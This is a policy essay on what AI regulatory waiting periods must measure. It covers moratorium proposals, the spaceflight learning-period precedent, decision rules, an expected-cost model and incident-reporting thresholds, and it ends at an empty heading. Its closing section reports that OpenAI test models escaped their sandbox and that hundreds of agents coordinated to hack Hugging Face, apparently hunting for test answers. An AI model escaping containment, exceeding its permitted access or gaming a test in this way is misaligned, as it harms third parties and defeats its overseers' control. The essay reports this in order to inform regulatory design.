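# What a regulatory waiting period for AI must measure to produce evidence

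## What a waiting period is and why its record matters

A regulatory waiting period is a set time in which a government postpones, suspends or forbids new rules on a technology, with learning as one of its stated aims. Lawmakers who regulate a young technology have to guess at its dangers, and rules based on a wrong guess can block useful products or address the wrong dangers. If lawmakers wait a few years, they may see what goes wrong and write better rules. Several such proposals for artificial intelligence have appeared in the United States since 2024, usually under the name "moratorium" or "learning period".

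A waiting period pauses laws written specifically for AI while the technology continues to be developed and used. This is nearly the opposite of the pause on AI development that some critics of the industry want. General statutes on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection usually still apply to companies that use AI.

The bluntest form of waiting period is a ban on rules. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local laws aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025), a guide from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government. Because the ban covered enforcement, it could have applied to laws that states had already passed, including any that required companies to report AI failures.

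Another form is pre-emption with an end date, in which a national law temporarily overrides state or local laws on the same matter. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill, would do this for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A government can also pass a law and then delay when it takes effect. The European Union was considering such a delay for its AI Act by June 2025, according to *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute.

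These forms differ in what happens if nobody learns anything. When a ban or a pre-emption lapses, the states regain their powers and the argument resumes where it stopped, so an empty record favours having no rules. A postponed law takes effect on its new date unless legislators change it again, which means an empty record favours regulation.

### The terms for what goes into the record

Suppose a chain of pharmacies puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about doses.

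An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, as when the chatbot tells a customer to take double the right dose of a painkiller, and the customer takes it and falls ill. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when the customer reads the same answer aloud at the counter and the pharmacist corrects it. Some definitions of "incident" include near misses, which can greatly change the count. An *adverse event*, a term some AI proposals have borrowed from medicine, is a harmful event that someone records after a product is in use, whether or not anyone has proved that the product caused it. A customer who faints the day after following the chatbot's advice has had an adverse event, even though the heat may have caused it.

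*Exposure* is how much people used the system, here the number of dose questions the chatbot answered in a month. The *baseline* is the rate of the same harm before the waiting period began, or without the AI system. Here it is how often customers took the wrong dose when they relied on the leaflet in the box. Twelve poisonings in a month would be alarming if the chatbot had answered a thousand questions, but if it had answered ten million, the rate might be lower than with the leaflet.

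### The case for waiting

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, proposed a "learning period moratorium" for AI in May 2024, in the R Street Institute's *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*. He took the proposal to a working group of the US House of Representatives in April 2025. Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, begins by noting that legislators across the country had introduced more than 900 AI bills by the end of March 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. Many of the state bills even defined "artificial intelligence" differently. Start-ups often cannot afford the lawyers that large companies can hire to sort this out. Thierer preferred that Congress override such laws outright, but he doubted that it could agree on what a national framework should contain, so he offered the moratorium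 as an alternative.

Thierer claims two benefits for it. New kinds of AI would have room to grow, which matters most to small firms and to developers who publish their models openly. Policymakers could also find out which problems deserve regulation by "testing predictions and policies before advancing new rules". Meanwhile, product recalls, civil rights law and ordinary lawsuits would deal with any harm. He cites two precedents: the limits Congress placed in 2004 on regulating commercial human spaceflight, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred certain state and local taxes and was made permanent by Congress in 2016.

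Stopping new rules makes room for innovation, but it does not produce knowledge by itself. To test a prediction, somebody has to write it down, decide what observation would count against it, and check for that observation. Thierer assigns nobody that job, and his filing does not say what to record or who should record it. It also sets no length for the waiting period and specifies no finding that would end it early or extend it.

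In the 2024 version, Thierer did ask federal agencies to review the policies that might already cover AI in their fields, consider whether they already overregulate it, and look for more uses of AI in public services. These are reasonable requests, but none of them would produce a count of people harmed, and an agency looking for overregulation is unlikely to find a gap in the law.

Thierer could answer, though he does not spell it out, that existing law stays in force, so lawsuits and recalls would go on producing evidence. They would, but slowly and with gaps. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Morris worm, a self-copying program that compromised 5–10% of the machines on the internet within a day in 1988. Prosecutors convicted its author under an existing computer-crime law, but the weaknesses that the worm had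 exploited remained. A court case can examine one event in depth without showing how many others there were.

Other advocates of waiting are no more specific about data. The AEI article argues for five years rather than ten, on the grounds that five is enough for Congress to study the technology and write a considered national law, but it doesn't specify what Congress would study. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that the best policy emerges from experience, and that the urge to regulate new tools such as AI companions cuts the learning period short. That is plausible, but the people with this experience are mostly users, and legislators learn from it only if someone passes it on.

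### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that governments should not wait for strong evidence before acting on AI. They do not object to evidence itself, but they say that because hardly anyone in the field has to produce it, a government that demands strong evidence first has in practice chosen inaction.

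Casper and colleagues argue in part that companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons to keep it to themselves. After Microsoft released its Bing Chat assistant in February 2023, it sometimes turned hostile and threatened users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. Worse, some evidence may never exist. Casper and colleagues quote ordinary legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may one day read the document to a jury. If companies behave this way without a duty to document, a waiting period that doesn't impose one gives them no reason to start.

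They also point out that a good record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had launched successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and that history was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. Casper and colleagues also cite tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which called for more research to delay regulation. This precedent shows that people can abuse a call for evidence, but not that those now calling for evidence about AI are doing so. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone in that camp alike.

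Their remedy depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that scientific uncertainty can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules reduce the uncertainty. They list fifteen objectives for process regulation, including registration of the most advanced models, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting, and regular reports on how people use a model after release. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the EU required these usage reports.

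How far this conflicts with Thierer's position depends on how burdensome the paperwork is. He lists "preemptive paperwork mandates" among the burdens that state bills would impose, and worries most about small firms. Casper and colleagues would place nearly all their proposed duties on the developers of the most advanced models, several of which have already promised to do some of these things voluntarily. In 2024 Thierer also allowed for "transparency and education-based measures" as a milder alternative to regulation. A duty to report incidents that applied only to large developers would not obviously defeat the purpose of his moratorium, though it would miss harms that only the businesses using a model can see.

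Casper and colleagues expect another objection, that reports collected now will be used to justify heavier rules later. They reply that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded people. This reply seems decisive when a waiting period's sponsors defend it as time to learn, since they can hardly object to lawmakers learning from the reports.

One of their targets was *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 statement by seventeen researchers. In it, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues held that the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues called the statement's milestones "unworkably vague" and objected that it did not disclose the industry ties of five of the seventeen. But the seventeen researchers asked for more than delay. They also wanted more transparency from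 developers, adverse event reporting, and a blueprint that would match possible findings, such as a specific model capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses. Casper and colleagues make a sharper criticism in a footnote, where they observe that the statement assigns regulators no particular role in the reporting.

By June 2025 much of this gap had closed. Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the 2024 statement, was also a lead writer of the California report. Governor Gavin Newsom had requested that report in the month he vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on advanced AI models. In it, Bommasani and his colleagues call adverse event reporting "a critical first step" toward weighing the costs and benefits of regulation with data. They argue that a reporting system can pick up harms that regulators did not think to list in advance, and that it places little burden on a company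 until something goes wrong. They favour mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, and would begin with a narrow set of harms so that the reports are consistent.

They acknowledge that in other fields many legally required reports are never filed, and that a government has to pay people to read the ones that are. They don't think reports can replace controlled trials and large studies. They also don't limit evidence to harms that have already happened, since people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode.

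### Passive and active waiting

*Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), argues that social media companies had no duty to monitor or report harms systematically, which left policymakers "largely blind" until crises, such as those over mental health, forced them to react. People who want early AI rules often say that governments moved too slowly on social media, but on the brief's account policymakers learned so little from the years of waiting because nobody had to keep a record of the harms.

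In passive waiting, time passes and those in charge hope to know more at the end of it. In active waiting, somebody has a duty to record what happens, and the record can change the decision that follows. Both parts are necessary. A thorough archive changes nothing if no legislator has to consult it, and a firm promise to review the policy after three years achieves little if the reviewers have only newspaper stories to go on. A proposed waiting period is passive if the same thing would happen next whether it ended with ten serious incidents or ten thousand.

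*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes a strategy for governing AI under uncertainty that comes closest to active waiting in recent American writing. Bullock (2026) sums it up as avoiding over-regulation in the short term while governments build up their capacity to act. People can still be harmed while the government watches, and early choices can become hard to change. Internet engineers, for example, built the first networks for a small, trusting community, and the security flaws remained for decades after the networks outgrew it. A record does not remove these risks, but it gives the public something in return for bearing them.

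Active waiting on AI has seven requirements:

1. Before the period starts, its designers must fix the questions it should answer and state which findings would lead to which regulatory choice.
2. The law needs a sound reporting threshold, meaning a legal test of which events companies must report, that catches the harms in question without burying them in trivia.
3. The reports have to arrive, although the people who know most about a failure often have the most to lose by describing it.
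4. Someone must collect figures on exposure and baselines, so that analysts can turn counts into rates.
5. Testers must track capabilities by measuring what AI models can do, again and again, with the same or linked tests, because a dangerous ability can exist before anyone has suffered from it.
6. People whom the AI companies do not control must check what those companies disclose.
7. There must be a comparison group, such as a state or country that did adopt rules, or nobody will be able to tell what the absence of rules changed.

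## Fixing the questions and the decision rule before the period starts

Congress's limit on regulating commercial human spaceflight, one of the two precedents Thierer cites for an AI moratorium, has lasted more than twenty years. Congress eventually asked the responsible agency how to tell when to end it, and also ordered an outside review. In 2023 the agency and the reviewers both concluded that the limit could end, but in 2025 an industry committee concluded that new rules could wait. They had no figure that could settle the matter because none had been agreed on beforehand.

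### The spaceflight learning period

In 2004 Congress gave the US Department of Transportation authority over the safety of people aboard private spacecraft and, in the same law, suspended most of that authority for eight years. The department delegates this authority to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also licenses launches to protect people on the ground. During the suspension, known as the learning period, the FAA generally cannot regulate a spacecraft's design or operation to protect the people on board. Passengers instead give informed consent by signing a form after the company tells them in writing what the risks are and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe.

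Congress chose eight years so that companies could start flying and build up "a body of safety lessons learned", according to a 2017 FAA report. The vehicles were still in development in 2012, so Congress extended the period to October 2015, and later to October 2023. Several short extensions followed, some only two months long, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). In December 2024 Congress moved the end to January 1, 2028, which would make the period about 23 years long instead of eight.

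The law has always contained an exception, which lets the FAA restrict a design feature or operating practice that has killed or seriously injured someone on board, or that has contributed to an event with a high risk of doing so. Only one event has met this test. In October 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight, killing one pilot and injuring the other. The FAA issued no new rules. The exception did not require it to, and the safety board that investigated the crash had not recommended any.

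For most of these years hardly anyone flew. GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, lists two operations with people aboard in 2014 and none from 2015 to 2017. It lists four in 2018, one in 2019, one in 2020, 11 in 2021, nine in 2022 and 12 in 2023, a total of 38 in six years. GAO counts re-entries as well as launches, so there were fewer trips than operations. The Congressional Research Service found 27 flights between January 2021 and June 2024, compared with GAO's 32 operations from 2021 to 2023.

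### Twenty-two indicators and no targets

In 2015 Congress gave the Secretary of Transportation 270 days to submit a report specifying "key industry metrics that might indicate readiness" for a safety framework that might include regulations. The FAA delivered the report in October 2017, more than a year late.

It contained 22 indicators. Some concerned the industry, such as why people were flying, how many companies offered flights and whether insurers would cover them. Others concerned the industry's voluntary safety work, namely problem reporting and technical standards, and a few concerned the FAA's authority and expertise. Nineteen of the 22 began with "the extent to which", and none came with a value that would show readiness.

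Several of the indicators could not have worked even if they had been given a value. Evidence of unsafe operations might mean that passengers needed protection, or that the industry was too immature for rules. Another indicator was the status of the learning period itself, so the ban on regulation counted as a sign that the government was not ready to regulate.

The FAA defended the loose wording of its indicators, explaining that they were not "pass/fail" and left Congress "maximum flexibility" over when and how to change course. *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (Ligor, Miller and colleagues, 2023), an outside review by the research organisation RAND, found that the FAA had often left key terms undefined and had not specified who would collect the data. The reviewers could not tell, for example, whether a pilot counted as a person flying for work.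 Several interviewees called the indicators vague, "perhaps deliberately so", and most of those involved seemed to have had little interest in committing in advance to particular targets.

The FAA then used the list to reach opposite conclusions. In 2019 it found that no part of the industry was ready for a new framework. Its 2022 report drew no conclusion about the industry's readiness. In the *U.S. Department of Transportation Evaluation of Commercial Human Space Flight Activities*, sent to Congress in September 2023, the FAA declared both the industry and itself ready, while admitting that the indicators had no "specific and measurable metrics".

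By 2023 three companies were flying people, but the FAA's own account of other indicators was discouraging. Companies had shown no interest in a shared system of voluntary safety reports, standards were less advanced than the agency had expected, and no third party checked whether anyone followed them. The 2017 report had also assumed that industry could take the lead until space travel became a means of transport, which it expected to be decades away. In 2023 people were still flying for adventure or for work. The FAA may have been right that it was time to regulate, but its indicators didn't establish that. The agency's industry advisers asked how it had used the indicators to reach that conclusion, and argued that regulation should wait until flights were routine, which "could take decades".

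Ligor and colleagues advised Congress to let the moratorium lapse and give the FAA more money and staff. They had not found that the moratorium had helped produce standards, metrics or readiness for regulation. Most of the people they interviewed rejected an all-or-nothing approach to regulation. Several thought data reporting and basic standards for fire suppression or emergency exits could come early, while detailed rules on vehicle design should wait because the designs still differed so much.

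The FAA had meanwhile set up a committee to advise on future rules. Its 25 members included representatives of Virgin Galactic, Boeing, SpaceX and Blue Origin, according to Flying's *FAA Readies to Regulate Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*. In April 2025, ten years after Congress had first asked for metrics, the committee recommended that the FAA adopt a new list of indicators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026). It also found no urgent need for a new framework, because the industry "remains in an early development phase".

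Companies that would have to obey the rules had an interest in this finding, but they also knew the vehicles best. Without an agreed test, outsiders couldn't tell whether the finding reflected the companies' interest or their knowledge. Congress had already granted the extension to 2028 four months earlier, with no new reporting duty.

### Failure to measure, or too little to measure

Congress may have kept extending the period because the industry was too young to have produced the lessons Congress was waiting for. Nobody could have compiled useful accident statistics in 2017, when no licensed vehicle had yet carried a passenger. Even by May 2025, there had been only 36 suborbital launches with people aboard, one of which ended in catastrophe, for a failure rate of 2.78%. A second crash would nearly have doubled that rate, and a short run of safe flights cannot rule out a fairly high risk.

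Others can reasonably call it a failure to measure. Much of what the FAA needed to know did not depend on passengers. The government could have required companies to report their vehicle tests, the faults they found and the standards they chose to follow, but it did not. FAA officials told GAO they did not know how many voluntary standards companies were using, or which ones, because the agency did not collect that information. RAND's team could not assess individual companies' safety practices because the companies treated them as trade secrets.

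The ban also kept the FAA from learning. Officials told GAO that they could not hire people for duties the agency had no legal authority to perform, and that uncertainty about when the ban would end had slowed their work on safety guidance. The agency took nine years to update the guidance it had published in 2014.

The shortage of flights explains the missing statistics, at least until about 2021, but setting a target doesn't require any flights. NASA set one for the private spacecraft that carry its astronauts, requiring each company to show, by analysing its design, that the estimated risk of losing the crew is no higher than 1 in 270. NASA relied on analysis because there was too little flight experience to calculate the risk from accidents. As the customer, it could demand design data that the FAA had no power to request for the same purpose, but Congress could have given the FAA that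 power.

Congress could also have measured the learning period in flights, if experience was what it lacked. A period that ended after the hundredth flight with people aboard would have allowed for the slow start without any extensions. A waiting period for AI could likewise run until a product has handled a set number of tasks. Widely used chatbots would reach that number quickly, but it might take years for a new kind of system or when the concern is a rare catastrophe. In those cases the spaceflight industry's argument has some force.

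### Writing the rule

A decision rule fixes in advance what will follow from each finding. To write one, the designers of a waiting period must start with more precise questions than whether an industry is ready, since almost any observation can support a yes or a no.

Each question should be a claim that data could refute. For a pharmacy chatbot that answers questions about doses, a workable claim would be: "In the second year, customers who rely on the chatbot will suffer no more serious poisonings per million than customers who relied on the leaflet." Data could refute this because it specifies the people, the harm, the time and the comparison, which "The chatbot is safe" does not.

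The case for waiting should also be stated as a claim that evidence could refute. Thierer expects existing law to deal with harms while new rules are on hold. A refutable version might be that in at least half of the serious incidents, the injured person will have obtained a remedy within eighteen months. Advocates of early rules also make claims, often that harm will grow as use grows, and a designer can write those down in the same way. If either side refuses to name any result that would count against its claim, that refusal is useful information for legislators before the period begins.

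The next step is to define the indicator, the quantity used to decide whether the claim is true. The definition has to specify the data source, the unit, who collects the data and how often. One indicator is rarely enough. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, a report on automated vehicles from a British transport research company, recommends combining lagging indicators with leading ones. A lagging indicator counts harm that has already occurred, such as poisonings. A leading indicator tracks something that is supposed to come before harm, such as the share of wrong answers the chatbot gives when inspectors ask it a hundred test questions each month.

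Leading indicators give earlier warning, but the evidence behind them is weaker. Lloyd's Register Foundation's review of workplace safety research, *The evidence base for occupational safety and health leading indicators*, found only observational studies of whether they improve safety, and rated more than 80% of those studies at moderate or high risk of bias. A cautious designer would investigate when a leading indicator gives a worrying result, but add new rules only after confirmed harm. This approach fails when the first confirmed harm could be a disaster. For such risks, new rules may have to take effect when a model shows a dangerous capability, for example by passing a test of dangerous skills.

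The designers then assign a consequence to each range of values, as the table below shows for the chatbot. All the figures in the table are invented, including the baseline of two serious poisonings per million customers given the leaflet.

| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Two or fewer per million at the end | The period ends without new rules |
| More than two, up to six, at the end | One extension of twelve months |
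| More than six at the end | The rules drafted during the period take effect |
| More than six in two successive quarters | The period ends early and the drafted rules take effect within 30 days |
| A company withholds its figures | The drafted rules apply to that company |

A real rule would also state how certain the count must be, because a few cases can move a small total past the threshold.

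The table allows one extension because the spaceflight period was extended so many times. Anyone who asks for more time should have to name the missing observation and explain how it will be obtained in the extra months. The December 2024 extension met neither condition.

A trigger that ends the waiting period early needs to impose a duty on the regulator. The spaceflight exception is a kind of trigger, and it is fairly broad because it covers dangerous events in which nobody was hurt. But it doesn't require the FAA to act, and it applies only to the feature or practice that caused the event. The agency may have had good reasons for not writing a rule after the 2014 crash, but a better exception would have required it to publish them by a fixed date.

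Regulators have to start drafting rules during the waiting period. The FAA estimated in 2023 that it would need about five years to get from the first committee meeting to a final rule. Even if Congress had let the period lapse right then, passengers would have flown without such rules until about 2028. The Congressional Research Service also reports concern that a high-profile accident could push Congress and the FAA to write rules hastily. A draft that has already gone through public comment lowers that risk.

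#### Who decides

Congress kept the spaceflight decision for itself and took advice from the FAA, which must by law both promote and regulate commercial spaceflight. A GAO director told Congress in 2021 that this dual role could create a conflict of interest. Congress had removed a similar dual role for aviation in 1996, after a high-profile accident.

It helps if different people certify the figures and choose the policy. An audit office that neither promotes nor regulates AI could certify that the rate was seven per million, and the consequence in the table would then follow unless the legislature voted otherwise. A decision rule is never fully binding, because a later legislature can change the law, but legislators who want to disregard a bad result would have to do so openly, in a recorded vote.

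Some of the officials and industry representatives RAND interviewed doubted that anyone could set specific, meaningful targets. Their doubts were reasonable because conditions change, and a target chosen in the first year may no longer be suitable in the third. Companies may also learn to manipulate the figures, for instance by classing a serious poisoning as a mild one. A designer can allow for these problems by letting the decision-maker depart from the rule for published reasons, and by fixing the definitions of harm as firmly as the thresholds. Vague indicators avoid both problems, but they allowed the FAA to call the industry unready in 2019 and ready in 2023 without testing either judgement.

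#### When the data are missing

The rule must also cover the case where the period produces no evidence. In spaceflight, missing evidence has favoured extending the period. Supporters of an extension argue that regulation should follow the industry's voluntary standards, but the companies write most of those standards. This gives them an incentive to work slowly, since they stay exempt for longer, though nobody has shown that they stalled on purpose. The FAA attributed the slow progress to cost and a shortage of engineers, and three companies told GAO that the FAA had contributed little to the standards meetings.

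A sensible default depends on why the data are missing. If a company has the figures and withholds them, the consequence should fall on that company, as in the last row of the table. If too few people have used the product, nobody is at fault, and the period can run until enough have. The hardest case is an agency that never built the reporting system. Defaulting to no rules would reward a government that wanted to avoid regulating. Defaulting to new rules would punish companies for an official's neglect and might tempt an agency that wanted rules to collect nothing. The legislature could assign the work in advance to a second body, such as the audit office, and set aside money for it.

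### What a wait is worth

The Congressional Research Service notes that some spaceflight stakeholders would prefer a benefit-cost analysis to a judgement of readiness made without measurable metrics. A small example, in arbitrary units of cost, shows how such an analysis treats the decision to wait.

Suppose a technology has a probability of 0.3 of being seriously harmful. Rules would prevent all the harm and would cost 10 units, whether or not the technology is harmful. If it is harmful and unregulated, it does 15 units of harm during the waiting period and 40 afterwards.

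Regulating now costs 10, whatever the truth.

Suppose the government waits and knows for certain by the end of the period whether the technology is harmful. If it is, the public has borne 15 units of harm and the government then adopts rules that cost 10, for a total of 25. If the technology is harmless, the government adopts no rules and the cost is zero. The expected cost is 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 0 = 7.5. This is 2.5 less than the cost of regulating now, because waiting has a 70% chance of avoiding unnecessary rules.

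Next, suppose that monitoring detects a harmful technology only half the time, though it never raises a false alarm. There are three possibilities:

- With probability 0.15 the technology is harmful and the monitors detect it. The cost is 15 + 10 = 25.
- With probability 0.15 it is harmful and they miss it. No rules follow, and the cost is 15 + 40 = 55.
- With probability 0.7 it is harmless, and the cost is zero.

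The expected cost is 0.15 × 25 + 0.15 × 55 = 3.75 + 8.25 = 12, so waiting is now worse than regulating at once.

Even a government that doesn't treat a quiet period as proof of safety has no reason to regulate after one in this example. If the monitors have found nothing, the probability that the technology is harmful is 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.18. The expected future harm is therefore about 0.18 × 40 = 7, which is less than the 10 that rules would cost. The government still loses on average because its evidence is poor, even though it interprets that evidence correctly.

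Without monitoring, the government knows no more at the end of the waiting period than it did at the start. Leaving the technology alone would then lead to an expected harm of 0.3 × 40 = 12, so the government adopts rules, which cost 10. Adding the expected harm during the wait, 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, brings the total to 14.5.

| Choice | Cost if harmful | Cost if harmless | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
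| Regulate now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait, and learn the truth | 25 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Wait, and detect half of harmful cases | 40 on average | 0 | 12 |
| Wait without monitoring, then regulate | 25 | 10 | 14.5 |
| Never regulate | 55 | 0 | 16.5 |

The same arithmetic shows how good monitoring must be for waiting to be worthwhile. If *d* is the chance of detecting a harmful technology, the expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × (55 − 30*d*), or 16.5 − 9*d*, which equals 10 when *d* is about 0.72. The formula holds only for *d* above roughly 0.22. Below that, finding no harm is such weak evidence of safety that the government should regulate anyway. With these losses, a waiting period is worthwhile only if its monitors would catch nearly three in four harmful technologies.

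The result depends heavily on the starting probability of serious harm. Above 0.4, regulating now has a lower expected loss than waiting, even if waiting would reveal for certain whether the harm is real. If monitoring would miss the harm half the time, the threshold falls to 0.25. People who disagree about whether to wait on AI may be disagreeing about this probability, so it helps to have them write down their estimates.

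Harm during the period matters nearly as much. With perfect monitoring, waiting remains the better choice until that harm reaches about 23 units, but with monitoring that detects harm only half the time, the limit is about 8. A trigger that ends the period early can reduce the harm. If monitors report at the halfway point and the harm they detect stops then, it totals 7.5 units instead of 15. The expected loss from waiting falls from 7.5 to 5.25 units with perfect monitoring, but only from 12 to about 10.9 with the weaker monitoring, because the trigger can't reduce harm that nobody detects.

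The example leaves out the cost of monitoring and the possibility of false alarms. The government could spend up to 2.5 on perfect monitoring before regulating now became cheaper than waiting. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the false alarm rate would add 0.7 to the cost of waiting.

It also assumes that rules are permanent once adopted. Suppose instead that the government regulates now, learns the truth just as well under the rules, and repeals them at the end of the period if it finds the technology harmless. If 3 of the 10 units of regulatory cost fall within the period, the expected cost of this strategy is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1. The expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × (15 + 7) = 6.6, even with perfect monitoring. Thierer would presumably doubt that the government could learn as well under the rules and that it would repeal them on time, since rules can prevent the uses a government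 wants to learn about and legislators seldom hurry to repeal them.

Finally, in the example, rules take effect as soon as the government wants them. Suppose instead that writing them takes as long as the waiting period. A government that decides to regulate at the start still suffers 4.5 units of expected harm while its officials write the rules, so its expected loss rises from 10 to 14.5. A government that drafts rules during the wait can adopt them at the end, and its expected loss is 7.5 with perfect monitoring or 12 with half-blind monitoring, plus the cost of drafting. Waiting is now better than deciding at the start with either kind of monitoring, but only if the law lets the agency prepare, and the spaceflight ban made preparation harder.

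The detection figure covers whether the government acts on warnings as well as whether monitors catch the harm, because a harm that officials discover and ignore does as much damage as one they never find. If monitors catch nine harmful technologies in ten, and the government acts on eight of every ten warnings, the effective rate is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, almost exactly the break-even point for waiting. If the government acts on only half the warnings, the rate drops to 0.45 and waiting produces a net loss of about 12.5.

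## Deciding which events are reported and what each report contains

Monitors can miss a harmful technology even when every company obeys the law, because the law may not require anyone to report the events that would reveal the harm. For example, in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems, and a California official later testified that the event fell below the reporting threshold of the state's AI safety law.

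### The legal tests, clause by clause

The EU AI Act requires companies to report a *serious incident*, a term that Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare with those in other laws and databases. An event qualifies if an incident or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
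- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties in EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A company has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else on the list.

The words "serious" and "irreversible" exclude many events. If an AI system cut off a city's water for a weekend and engineers then restored it, the company could argue that the disruption was reversible. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, offers governments a similar list as a benchmark, but omits most of these qualifiers. Its list includes any injury, any disruption of critical infrastructure, harm to communities, and breaches of laws that protect labour and intellectual property rights.

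Neither definition covers near misses, so a customer whose pharmacist catches the chatbot's mistake appears in neither count. The OECD has a separate term, *AI hazard*, for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). A regulator that uses both "incident" and "hazard" can count harms and near misses separately, which is safer than adding them together.

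The AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws heavily on news stories, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. This standard suits researchers who would rather sort out doubtful cases later than lose them. It would work badly as a legal duty, because a company would have to file a report whenever somebody made an accusation. The AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, also includes potential harm, but only from events that have become public. That test would be circular in a disclosure law, because companies would only have to disclose events that were already public.

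California's SB 53 uses a much narrower category, the *critical safety incident*. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
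- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or assault without meaningful human oversight.

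Only the deception clause plainly covers an event that has harmed nobody, so SB 53 leaves out nearly all near misses.

A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority can be a police force, so Cal OES may learn of the most urgent incidents after other authorities do. Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially through the portal on Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center page, but the law doesn't require Cal OES to review these reports, only those from developers.

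SB 53's reporting duty applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A pharmacy chain that builds a chatbot on such a model does not have this duty, even if its staff are the first to learn of a poisoning. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, adopts California's definition of a reportable event but allows only 72 hours for a report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An earlier version of the act tied reportable events to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. With the shorter deadline, New York officials will learn about the same kinds of events as California officials, but sooner.

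### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face's systems, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had given them a cybersecurity test, and they were apparently looking for the answers. The models ran as many *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

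Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to the public broadcaster KQED. OpenAI then voluntarily disclosed its part, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His reading is easy to follow for three of the four kinds of incident. Nobody had tampered with a model's weights or been injured through loss of control. The models had evaded their developer and carried out a cyberattack, both part of the definition of catastrophic risk, but that definition also requires 50 casualties or a billion dollars in losses.

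The deception clause is harder to rule out. The models had got past OpenAI's controls, and a test of hacking skill is arguably not designed to make a model deceive its developer. A lawyer would still have to show that the escape involved deceptive techniques aimed at OpenAI and demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote that it "seems far from clear" whether the breach triggered mandatory disclosure under California, New York or Illinois law.

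In the next ambiguous case, the developer will be the first to judge whether the event qualifies, and if it decides the event does not, Cal OES will receive nothing to check. The designer of a waiting period could fix this with little extra work by requiring companies to keep a list of the events they considered and rejected, with a one-sentence reason for each, and to show it to the regulator on request.

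#### What changed afterwards

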